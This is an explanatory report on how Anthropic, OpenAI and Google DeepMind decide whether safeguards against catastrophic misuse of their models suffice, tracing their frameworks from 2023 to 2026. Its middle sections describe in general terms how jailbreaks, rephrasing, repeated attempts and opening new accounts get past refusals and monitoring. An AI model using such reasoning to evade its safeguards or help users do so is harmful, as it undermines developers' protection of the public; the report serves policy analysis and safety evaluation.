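# How frontier-risk teams judge whether AI misuse safeguards are sufficient

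## How risk teams judged models before the revisions

Frontier-risk teams are groups inside AI companies that assess whether a new model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. They rely mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with such harm. Until about the end of 2024, teams largely used the results to judge whether a model was safe to release, at least with respect to catastrophic misuse. Since then, teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also had to help judge whether the safeguards around a dangerous model are good enough to release it to the public.

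Misuse safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, banning accounts, restricting access, and running classifiers, which are separate models that scan prompts or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a domain, so someone who has one does not need a new jailbreak for each question. Companies look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, which means authorising people to try to defeat a system to measure how well it holds up.

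Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model, compared with other available tools, so a model that only repeats what any textbook explains gives no uplift. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a company's own framework requires stronger protections. Residual risk is the risk that remains once those protections are in place, and the sufficiency judgment is the decision that this risk is low enough for a given release.

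### The first teams

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. Aleksander Madry was to lead the team, which would combine capability assessment, evaluations and internal red-teaming. The listed risks were individually tailored persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and models that copy and sustain themselves without human help. OpenAI disputes a newspaper report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

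OpenAI's Preparedness team measured how dangerous models were, while other teams built most of the protections. OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023 that the new team would complement its Safety Systems team, which worked on deploying models safely, and its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning future superintelligent systems. Measurement and protection were still divided in February 2025, when an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) described Preparedness as the team that identifies, forecasts and quantifies frontier capabilities. The update assigned the robustness of models to research teams and usage policies to platform safety teams.

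Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a month before the OpenAI announcement. Its staff had already tested a model similar to Claude 2, then its newest, for biological risks, in work the company called frontier red-teaming. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had helped test whether the model could act autonomously. The policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports to the board every quarter on how well the company is carrying out its commitments. Google DeepMind's comparable *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, credits eight developers, including Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, who worked under a group of leaders that included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

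### The argument from lack of capability

For the models of that period, all this work supported the argument that a model could be released because it was not capable enough to be dangerous, whatever its safeguards. OpenAI stated this argument most plainly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), when the company was about to abandon it. OpenAI explained that the limitations of its models had until then given it confidence in deploying them, and that its strongest models, even without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

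The reasoning starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how, which determines the kind of help an attacker would need. Evaluators then try as hard as they can to get that help from a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. If even that version cannot supply it, no jailbreak can extract it from the public version, because a jailbreak removes obstacles but adds no knowledge. The argument therefore does not depend on the quality of the refusals, classifiers or monitoring. It also does not depend on preventing theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, because the stolen model could not supply the help either.

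The evidence at the time fairly consistently suggested that models added little risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its label for models that show early signs of dangerous capability but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. Claude 2 sometimes produced information about catastrophic misuse that a person could not easily find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk of actual harm by much. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document released with that model, reported that evaluators tested the model throughout training and used custom training where it might bring out more ability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommended pre-mitigation ratings of borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation group METR,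 reported that current models could give detailed advice relevant to a biological weapon but were not substantially more helpful than a search engine. It cited a RAND red-team exercise, an OpenAI experiment and Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models.

How much to trust such a finding depends on how much effort went into the tests. Refusals are the most obvious source of error, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic warned of these false negatives in 2023, and OpenAI later made it a rule to test a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals. The distortion can be large. On two laboratory-biology tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90% of the questions. Yet they outscored the newer model being tested when SecureBio counted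 only the questions they had answered.

A deeper difficulty, which Anthropic conceded in the same policy, is that nobody can put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. Better prompts or tools may bring out an ability that the evaluators missed. To leave a buffer, Anthropic would test its models each time effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms) grew fourfold, and would design the tests to give warning about sixfold before the real threshold. If a model narrowly passed one check, its effective compute would still have to grow at least about 1.5 times after the next check to reach the threshold. Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme with a sixfold interval. These numbers are judgments about how fast capability grows with compute, and Anthropic said the design aimed to limit overshoot, not rule it out.

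The argument also fails once a model crosses the threshold. By April 2025 OpenAI expected that to happen soon. It wrote that it would have to design and deploy safeguards it could rely on, which required more company-wide planning than measuring capabilities had.

### Safeguards in the first frameworks

Every model then on the market could be judged safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities, so the first frameworks treated safeguards mostly as a matter for later models. METR found that all three frameworks set capability thresholds and called for stronger protections once a model came near them. The frameworks differed considerably in how they described those protections.

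Anthropic was the most specific. Its ASL-3 level covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. For these models, it committed that world-class experts would red-team each deployment and fail to obtain information that significantly enables a catastrophe. Anthropic pointed out in its announcement that it was committing to this result, not merely to doing the red-teaming, which it expected to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Red-teamers would test the model with refusal training and misuse detection in place, to reflect realistic use. The capability threshold, however, ignored refusal training, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove it with further training for less than 1% of the original training cost. The policy also provided for classifiers, quick repair of newly found jailbreaks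 and, in limited cases, vetted access, in which checked users get a version of the model with fewer safeguards but other controls.

Google DeepMind called its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sketched four levels of deployment mitigation, numbered 0 to 3. At level 1, the company would apply the prevailing industry safeguards and red-team them periodically. At level 2, it would make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It would use the safety case to set a robustness target and deploy only after showing that the safeguards met it. Level 3 meant preventing access to the capability altogether, which Google DeepMind considered an open research problem. It described the scheme as illustrative and had not yet matched the mitigation levels to particular thresholds.

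Neither company, then, had a procedure it could run on a finished model to get a verdict on its safeguards. OpenAI did.

### Scoring a model before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated model risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy). For CBRN, a model was low risk if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium risk if it meaningfully helped people who were already experts. It was high risk if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known threat, or help an expert develop a new one. One criterion for critical risk was that the model could help anyone create a known threat, even without training.

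Each category received two grades. For the pre-mitigation grade, the Preparedness team would evaluate the model without safeguards, testing both the base model with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. For the post-mitigation grade, it would run the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards, again looking for the worst known case. The highest grade in any category became the overall grade. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grade was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that grade was high or below. A high pre-mitigation grade also triggered tighter security against theft of the weights.

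The framework included a mock scorecard, with its percentages left blank, showing how OpenAI expected this to work. In one entry, a model cannot find and complete freelance jobs on its own but completes a share of them with some technical assistance. After mitigation that share falls to zero, which helps lower the autonomy grade from medium to low. A longer scenario follows a model that scores high on persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group's chair accepts the evidence, the Preparedness team collects proposed mitigations from other teams, and OpenAI's leadership approves the plan. The safeguarded model then scores medium on repeated evaluations, an outside audit confirms the result, and OpenAI releases the model.

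The rule was appealing because it used one scale for both danger and safety and turned a hard judgment into a comparison. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework had exceeded his expectations but relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

The published ratings include no difficult cases for the rule. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium overall before mitigation, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) gives medium in all four categories for a research agent released that February. A model that starts at medium passes a test of medium or below even if its safeguards do nothing. OpenAI dropped the terms low and medium two months later, saying they had played no operational part in its Preparedness work.

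### Why re-running the evaluations misleads

OpenAI admitted in the change log of its 2025 framework that re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model was a "flawed approach". It did not explain the flaw there, but the flaw is easy to infer.

In an invented example, the helpful-only version of a model correctly answers 160 of 200 open-ended questions about dangerous biology, a score of 80%. The developer then trains the model to refuse, and it answers only two of the same questions correctly, a score of 1%. A model that knew almost no biology would score about the same, and both would receive the same grade on OpenAI's scale. But the refusing model is riskier to release. It still has all 160 answers and might give them to someone who phrases the questions differently from the evaluators, whereas no phrasing could get those answers from a model that doesn't know them.

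An attacker does not have to ask a question as it is worded in a capability evaluation. He can claim to be a vaccine researcher, split the question into harmless-looking parts, ask in another language, and use each refusal to choose the next attempt. The evaluation questions stay fixed and plainly worded because they were written to find out what the model knows. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called refusal training a strong mitigation for explicitly malicious prompts but warned that it can leave a model brittle when the user obscures the intent. A developer could even lower the post-mitigation score by training on prompts that resemble the test, and gain little protection against other prompts.

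In 2023 OpenAI promised to look for the worst known case both with and without safeguards. But the techniques it named for eliciting capability, such as tailored prompts and fine-tuning, improve the performance of a model that already complies with requests. Getting past a safeguard takes a different skill. Evaluators who seriously tried to do it would be red-teaming, and they would learn most from how much work each success took, which a grade from low to critical doesn't record.

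Developers and testers often summarise safeguards as an average rate over a fixed set of prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for instance, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk set. Such figures are useful for comparing models, but they describe a user who asks each question once and accepts the reply. A determined attacker will ask again, and the averages don't show how much effort that attacker would need to get an answer.

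Suppose, in another invented example, that a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. The table gives the same calculation for other invented refusal rates.

| Refusal rate per attempt | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
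|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting a safeguard's failure rate by a factor of ten makes an attacker work about ten times as long for the same odds of success. This helps, but how much depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, repeated attempts can be either less or more likely to succeed than it implies. If the model always gives way on one topic in 100 and never on the others, its average refusal rate is still 99%, but an attacker interested in a single topic has a 1% chance of success whether he tries once or 100 times. If instead one phrasing in 100 works on every topic and the others never work, the average is again 99%, but an attacker who tries all 100 phrasings is certain to succeed. An evaluator who knows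 only that the refusal rate is 99% therefore can't tell whether the chance of success over 100 attempts is 1%, 63% (the figure under independence) or 100%.

A universal jailbreak is a phrasing that works across questions, and it matters more when the attacker needs more help. Building a weapon takes many answers. If a project needs 20 of them, and each attempt succeeds independently 1% of the time, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts on average. With a jailbreak that works on 90% of questions, he needs about 22, once he has found it or copied it from someone else. The refusal rate on a fixed test that does not contain the jailbreak would be 99% both before and after its discovery.

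Those 2,000 attempts would also be hard to hide. The re-run evaluation does not account for this because it tests the model alone, without account monitoring. If, in the invented example, each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and bans the user, then on each attempt the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding and about a 5% chance of losing his account. His chance of ever succeeding from that account is roughly one in six, however many times he tries. If he can open five accounts in turn, his chance rises to about 60%. Much of the value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is for a banned user to open another account, which testing the model alone cannot measure.

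The same gap appears with access restrictions. OpenAI's 2023 framework lists restricting deployment to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation. But a model that vetted scientists use without refusals would score the same before and after that mitigation, and a literal reading of the rule would forbid its release. The problem comes from the scale, whose grades are named as risk levels but describe what a model can do, so a safeguard could lower the score only by making the model behave like a less capable one. OpenAI corrected this in 2025, when it stated that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

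Leaving out attackers' persistence makes a safeguarded system look safer than it is, and leaving out monitoring and access controls makes it look more dangerous. An evaluator cannot fix the score by adding a safety margin, because the score does not show which error is larger. OpenAI replaced it with separate assessments of each safeguard, gathered in a Safeguards Report that sets out the protections and the evidence that they suffice. Anthropic had begun to do much the same under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). One measure OpenAI now suggests for jailbreak resistance is "success per resources", which is what red-teamers achieve for the time and effort they put in.

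## What the revised frameworks require of safeguards

Once the companies stopped relying on a score for the safeguarded model, they needed another way to decide whether its protections were good enough. Anthropic published its revised framework in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. In broad terms, all three have the developer argue that its safeguards will hold, and people with authority over the release accept or reject the argument. The frameworks differ on which attackers the safeguards must stop, what evidence the developer must provide, and what happens if that evidence falls short.

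### Anthropic's seven criteria

Anthropic applies stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold. For CBRN weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic compares this help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. It treats a model as having reached the threshold unless it can show that the model falls well short of it.

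Those rules are the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the company has to meet seven criteria to show this. The wording below follows version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, whose change log lists no changes to the criteria since October 2024.

1. Threat modelling: Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has mapped the threats, and the routes by which an adversary could catastrophically misuse the deployed system, and it commits to revising the map.
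2. Defence in depth: it builds a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that get past the earlier ones.
3. Red-teaming: it shows that attackers whose access and resources are realistic are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help, from any system open to general users, that would make them far more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would.
4. Rapid remediation: it shows that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other compromises promptly enough to keep the whole system from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm.
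5. Monitoring: it specifies in advance the empirical evidence that would show the system operating within the accepted range of risk, and defines a process for regular review.
6. Trusted users: it sets criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and demonstrates that other controls, such as vetting and log retention, provide equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments: it documents how its models will meet the other criteria on a partner's platform, where the safeguards may differ.

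The red-teaming criterion is the one that safeguards could most plainly fail, but it counts only help that attackers elicit consistently and that gives them uplift. One useful answer obtained by luck is not enough. The consistency requirement fits Anthropic's threat models at this threshold. Anthropic explained in the version 2.2 change log that these involve large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft of the weights.

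This is still a less demanding test than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required world-class experts to try to get such help and fail. In a footnote to the new criterion, Anthropic declined to set the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. It reasoned that a principled pass mark depends on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks.

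Suppose red-teamers need 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the developer usually spots and repairs such a jailbreak after a day of use, an attacker gets only a day's help for 200 hours of work, and building a weapon takes much longer than a day. If the repair takes six months, the attacker may get all the help he needs for the same work. A pass mark of 200 hours could therefore be ample or far too low, depending on how quickly the developer repairs jailbreaks.

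In the same footnote, Anthropic warned that the red-teaming criterion may be difficult or impossible to meet if a company publishes a model's weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning probably makes it easy to remove or bypass the safeguards. If so, a developer applying this standard could rarely publish the weights of a model past the threshold.

The criteria don't specify which layers count as defence in depth. In a non-binding plan dated the day version 2 took effect, Anthropic described four that it was building: access controls fitted to the expected users, classifiers that scan prompts and answers in real time, slower classifiers that examine the model's answers in more detail, and procedures for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. The 2023 policy had required several measures of this kind. Anthropic removed these requirements because it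 wanted ones that were "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could adapt the safeguards as it learned more.

Anthropic sets out its case that its safeguards are sufficient in a Safeguards Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept or reject. If it cannot make the case, it has to restrict deployment. It may first try interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a less capable model for a dangerous subject, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If these are not enough, it will replace the model with one below the threshold until it can meet the standard, though it expected to need this only rarely. Weak misuse safeguards do not by themselves require a pause in training more capable models, because Anthropic ties that pause to its separate standard for protecting the weights.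 The company has to renew approval at least once a year.

### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its Safeguards Reports parallel the ones in Anthropic's updated policy. OpenAI's method differs in that it builds the case up from individual safeguards.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it can give novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not define "sufficiently".

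For each proposed deployment, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways in which the harm could come about and the safeguards that would address each of them. For every safeguard it then has to choose a method of measuring efficacy and set an efficacy threshold. The Safeguards Report should contain:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about in this deployment, each matched to its safeguards and security controls;
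- details of how effective those safeguards are;
- an assessment of the residual risk;
- any notable limitations of the information.

The report can rest on three kinds of claim about safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI lists possible evidence for each, but stresses that the list is illustrative and that many of the techniques need further research.

- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The evidence could include the results of expert red-teaming, the outcome of public bounties for jailbreaks, and the number of jailbreaks that monitoring turned up in earlier deployments.
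- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, automated and human monitors stop or catch the user before the misuse reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm". The evidence could include how many harmful requests the monitors detect, how fast staff respond, how long a known jailbreak survives, and how many accounts red-teamers can open without detection.
- Trust-based access: the people who get access will not use it in a way that poses the risk. The only evidence OpenAI suggests here is gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse.

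For each plausible known route to severe harm, a developer must support at least one of these claims, and one can be enough. A developer could therefore give a small group of vetted scientists a model that answers dangerous questions, relying on trust-based access alone, which a literal reading of the 2023 rule would have forbidden. A drawback is that some deployments may depend on a single kind of protection. Trust-based access also has the weakest evidence, because monitoring a gradual release can show that someone was wrongly trusted only after that person has the model.

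OpenAI's requirement for an efficacy threshold is the closest any of the three companies comes to a pass mark. However, OpenAI gives no example of a threshold, and its list of what a Safeguards Report should contain includes efficacy but not thresholds. If a team decides that a monitor must flag 95% of dangerous conversations, the framework doesn't explain how to judge whether 95% is high enough or how to combine that figure with the results of a jailbreak test.

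The Safety Advisory Group weighs the report alongside the model's capability level, the harms in the threat model and the baseline risk from other developers' models. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and its leadership makes the final decision. If a deployed safeguard later seems not to work as expected, the company will check the information and review whether the safeguards still suffice. Unlike Anthropic in version 2, it does not promise to withdraw the model.

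OpenAI committed to halt further development of models that reach the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any when it published the framework.

### Google DeepMind's procedure

By version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced its four illustrative levels of deployment mitigation with a procedure that applies when a model reaches a misuse Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, compared with a world without generative AI, to add to expected harm at a severe scale.

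The developers first build a set of safeguards aimed at the capability, which may include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching and user verification. They test the set with automated evaluations and red-teaming, improve it, and repeat, writing a safety case as they go. (How a team constructs such a case is the subject of the next section.) The case can take five considerations into account:

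- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk;
- how likely misuse is, how likely attackers are to get around the safeguards, and with what consequences;
- the scope of the deployment, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one;
- the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models;
- how often related events have happened in the past, and how severe they were.

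A governance body then reviews the case. This review came before general availability in version 2, but comes before any external deployment in version 3.0. The reviewers should find the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that the increase in the likelihood of severe harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level".

The fifth consideration is an odd one to rely on. Google DeepMind reasons that safeguards would not have to be as strong if the data suggest few attempts to misuse models at this level. But models with these capabilities are new, so the data cover only a short time. OpenAI, by contrast, warns in its framework that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

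The table compares the three standards as they stood in 2025, before the next round of rewrites.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be stopped | Threat actors with realistic access and resources; for CBRN weapons, mainly people with basic technical backgrounds | Malicious users, on every plausible known route to severe harm; for biological and chemical weapons, mainly novices | For CBRN weapons, actors with low to medium resources |
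| What counts as proof | A Safeguards Report showing that the safeguards meet all seven criteria | A Safeguards Report that matches each route to safeguards of measured efficacy and assesses residual risk | A safety case based on testing and threat modelling |
| What follows from failure | Interim measures of equal assurance or, if those fall short, withdrawal of the model | More evaluation, stronger safeguards or different release conditions; at Critical, a halt to development | No external deployment until reviewers find the safety case adequate |

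### If a competitor is less careful

All three companies leave themselves some room to relax if another developer releases a dangerous model with weak protections. OpenAI sets this out in most detail, in a clause on marginal risk, meaning the risk its own model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, the baseline risk in the world could rise significantly, and OpenAI's safeguards could do less to reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

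1. it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The reasoning behind the clause is that an attacker who can already get help from a careless competitor's model gains little from getting the same help from OpenAI's. This holds only if the competitor's model is about as capable as OpenAI's and about as easy to obtain. If OpenAI's model were better, relaxing its safeguards would give the attacker something new, which the first condition ought to prevent.

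OpenAI included the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but its effect depends on how well the competitor's model is protected. If someone published the weights of a dangerous model with no protections at all, almost any safeguard would be more protective, and OpenAI could meet the condition after dropping most of its own safeguards. The first condition is therefore the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it holds.

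The Safety Advisory Group also weighs baseline risk from other developers' models as one of four factors in every sufficiency judgment. OpenAI does not explain whether a competitor's release could change the outcome of that ordinary judgment without the three conditions applying.

Anthropic made a similar reservation in a footnote to version 2. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote does not include OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the less careful developer. At Google DeepMind, the safeguards on other companies' models are one of the five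 factors in a safety case, so reviewers may consider them without a special procedure or public announcement.

### No stated level of assurance

None of these standards specifies how much assurance is enough. Under Anthropic's standard, attackers must be "highly unlikely" to succeed, while OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Google DeepMind must bring it to "an acceptable level". OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a size, thousands of deaths or injuries, but no probability. A company could accept a one in a thousand chance of such an event each year, or one in a million, and use the same words for both.

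A vague standard matters most when the evidence is mixed. If red-teamers worked for 300 hours and got seriously useful answers to 4 of the 20 questions a weapons project would need answered, one reviewer might conclude that no attacker could consistently get help. Another might think that the four answers were the hard ones, or that another 300 hours would produce the rest. Both would be applying Anthropic's criterion as written, and an outsider could not show that either had broken it. A vague standard also lets a company decide what counts as enough after it has seen the results, when the model is finished and the release date is close. Anthropic recognised part of the problem in 2026, when it wrote that one developer's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's".

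The companies give several reasons for leaving the required level of safeguards open. Anthropic argues that how well one safeguard must perform depends on the strength of the others. Google DeepMind argues that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It adds that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation", and that the right ones differ by capability. OpenAI describes the safeguards and tests it lists as examples of its thinking, not a definitive checklist.

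Anthropic's experience gives these reasons some support. A year after its 2023 policy set the sixfold buffer for capability tests, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It dropped the number in version 2 of the policy. A precise pass mark for safeguards written in 2024 might have been just as hard to apply.

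But the same review also shows that precise requirements make small shortfalls detectable. Because the policy set the interval at three months, Anthropic could report that one round of evaluations had finished three days late. Nobody could detect a shortfall that small against a requirement to be "highly unlikely" to fail.

Anthropic's argument about monitoring and jailbreaks is a good reason not to set a required number of red-teaming hours in isolation. It is a weaker reason not to state an overall level of risk, since a company could name the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it would accept and let its engineers choose how to stay below it. The main obstacle to stating a risk level is that no one has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate the probability, so any figure would rest on expert guesses and could make them seem more authoritative than they are.

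A more modest remedy is to publish the pass marks for particular safeguards before testing begins. OpenAI already has to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and version 2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk. Neither company committed to publishing these criteria before it had the results, which would let outsiders check them.

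### What the third versions changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and made the idea behind the old footnote about competitors the basis of the whole document. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if one paused to add protections while others went ahead without them, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

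Anthropic's own plan for misuse is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers (the system it built to block such help), controlled exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, and bounties for people who report jailbreaks. The classifier commitment is more concrete than anything in the seven criteria because an evaluator could compare the new system with the old one. The threshold is narrower than before because it no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons.

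Anthropic has dropped the seven criteria, explaining that it had found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. Its industry-wide recommendation is that a developer make "a strong argument" that neither individuals nor fairly small teams will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. This would probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably get around the protections. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

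In the new policy, Anthropic also no longer promises to withdraw a model whose safeguards fall short. It does commit to delaying development or deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but could not speed up AI research to that degree would trigger neither commitment. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other cases and said it would strongly consider doing so.

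The loosening is clearest for more dangerous models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a higher CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected to require stronger protections for these models, called ASL-4, but had not yet defined them. The nearest equivalent in version 3 is a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to share policy proposals with governments. The higher standard, under which even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, is now only a recommendation to the industry.

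In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, this novel-weapons threshold covered significant help towards weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3, from May 2026, lowered the scale to harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also specified that the model must be able to replace the scarce expertise of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. The new threshold includes smaller catastrophes but excludes models that give expert teams useful help short of replacing such a specialist, so whether it is stricter overall depends on which kind of model is developed first.

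Other parts of version 3 are stricter, mostly about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, with some redactions. For each threat model, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. The company must acknowledge models it considers seriously risky in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the industry's overall risk is high and the company relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to it, the company must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve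 the report.

Anthropic must now tell the public more about the risk it is taking, but it is less firmly committed to keeping that risk below a set standard. The old policy's footnote on competitors also allowed Anthropic to depart from its standard, but only by openly changing the policy. Under version 3, a release can fall short of the industry recommendation without breaching the policy, as long as Anthropic reports the shortfall.

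Google DeepMind moved slightly in the other direction in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, which added a lower tier called the Tracked Capability Level. For CBRN weapons, this tier covers models that could help actors with low to medium resources cause significant but not severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company has to assess the residual risk and have a governance body accept it. The framework still requires a full safety case only at the higher Critical Capability Levels.

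Several smaller edits tightened the wording. In version 3.0, a model past a misuse threshold posed an acceptable risk "if, for example", the safeguards had reduced the risk far enough. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes that reduction a condition instead of an illustration. The example of good evidence also changed. In version 3.0, tests might suggest that the risk was substantially lower than it would be without any safeguards, but a very dangerous model could meet that standard and still be dangerous. In version 3.1, tests might suggest that threat actors "are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards".

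Two edits weakened Google DeepMind's framework. The company may now skip the capability assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, when reviewers find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. It also dropped the word "reliably" from its 2025 statement that its process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk.

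## Arguing from a threat model to residual risk

The revised frameworks require developers to argue that their safeguards suffice, but do not explain how. Two publications from 2025 supply much of the method. In February the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published five steps for judging misuse safeguards. In May *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applied those steps to a hypothetical developer and ended with an estimate of the harm its model would add each year.

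A developer first names the people it is worried about and the routes by which they could cause harm. It then matches each route to safeguards, measures how well they work, combines the measurements and states what risk is left. Mistakes at the start are the hardest to notice later. For example, if a developer never thinks of customers who reach its model through a partner's platform, it will measure nothing there, and its other measurements will look complete.

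### The UK institute's five steps

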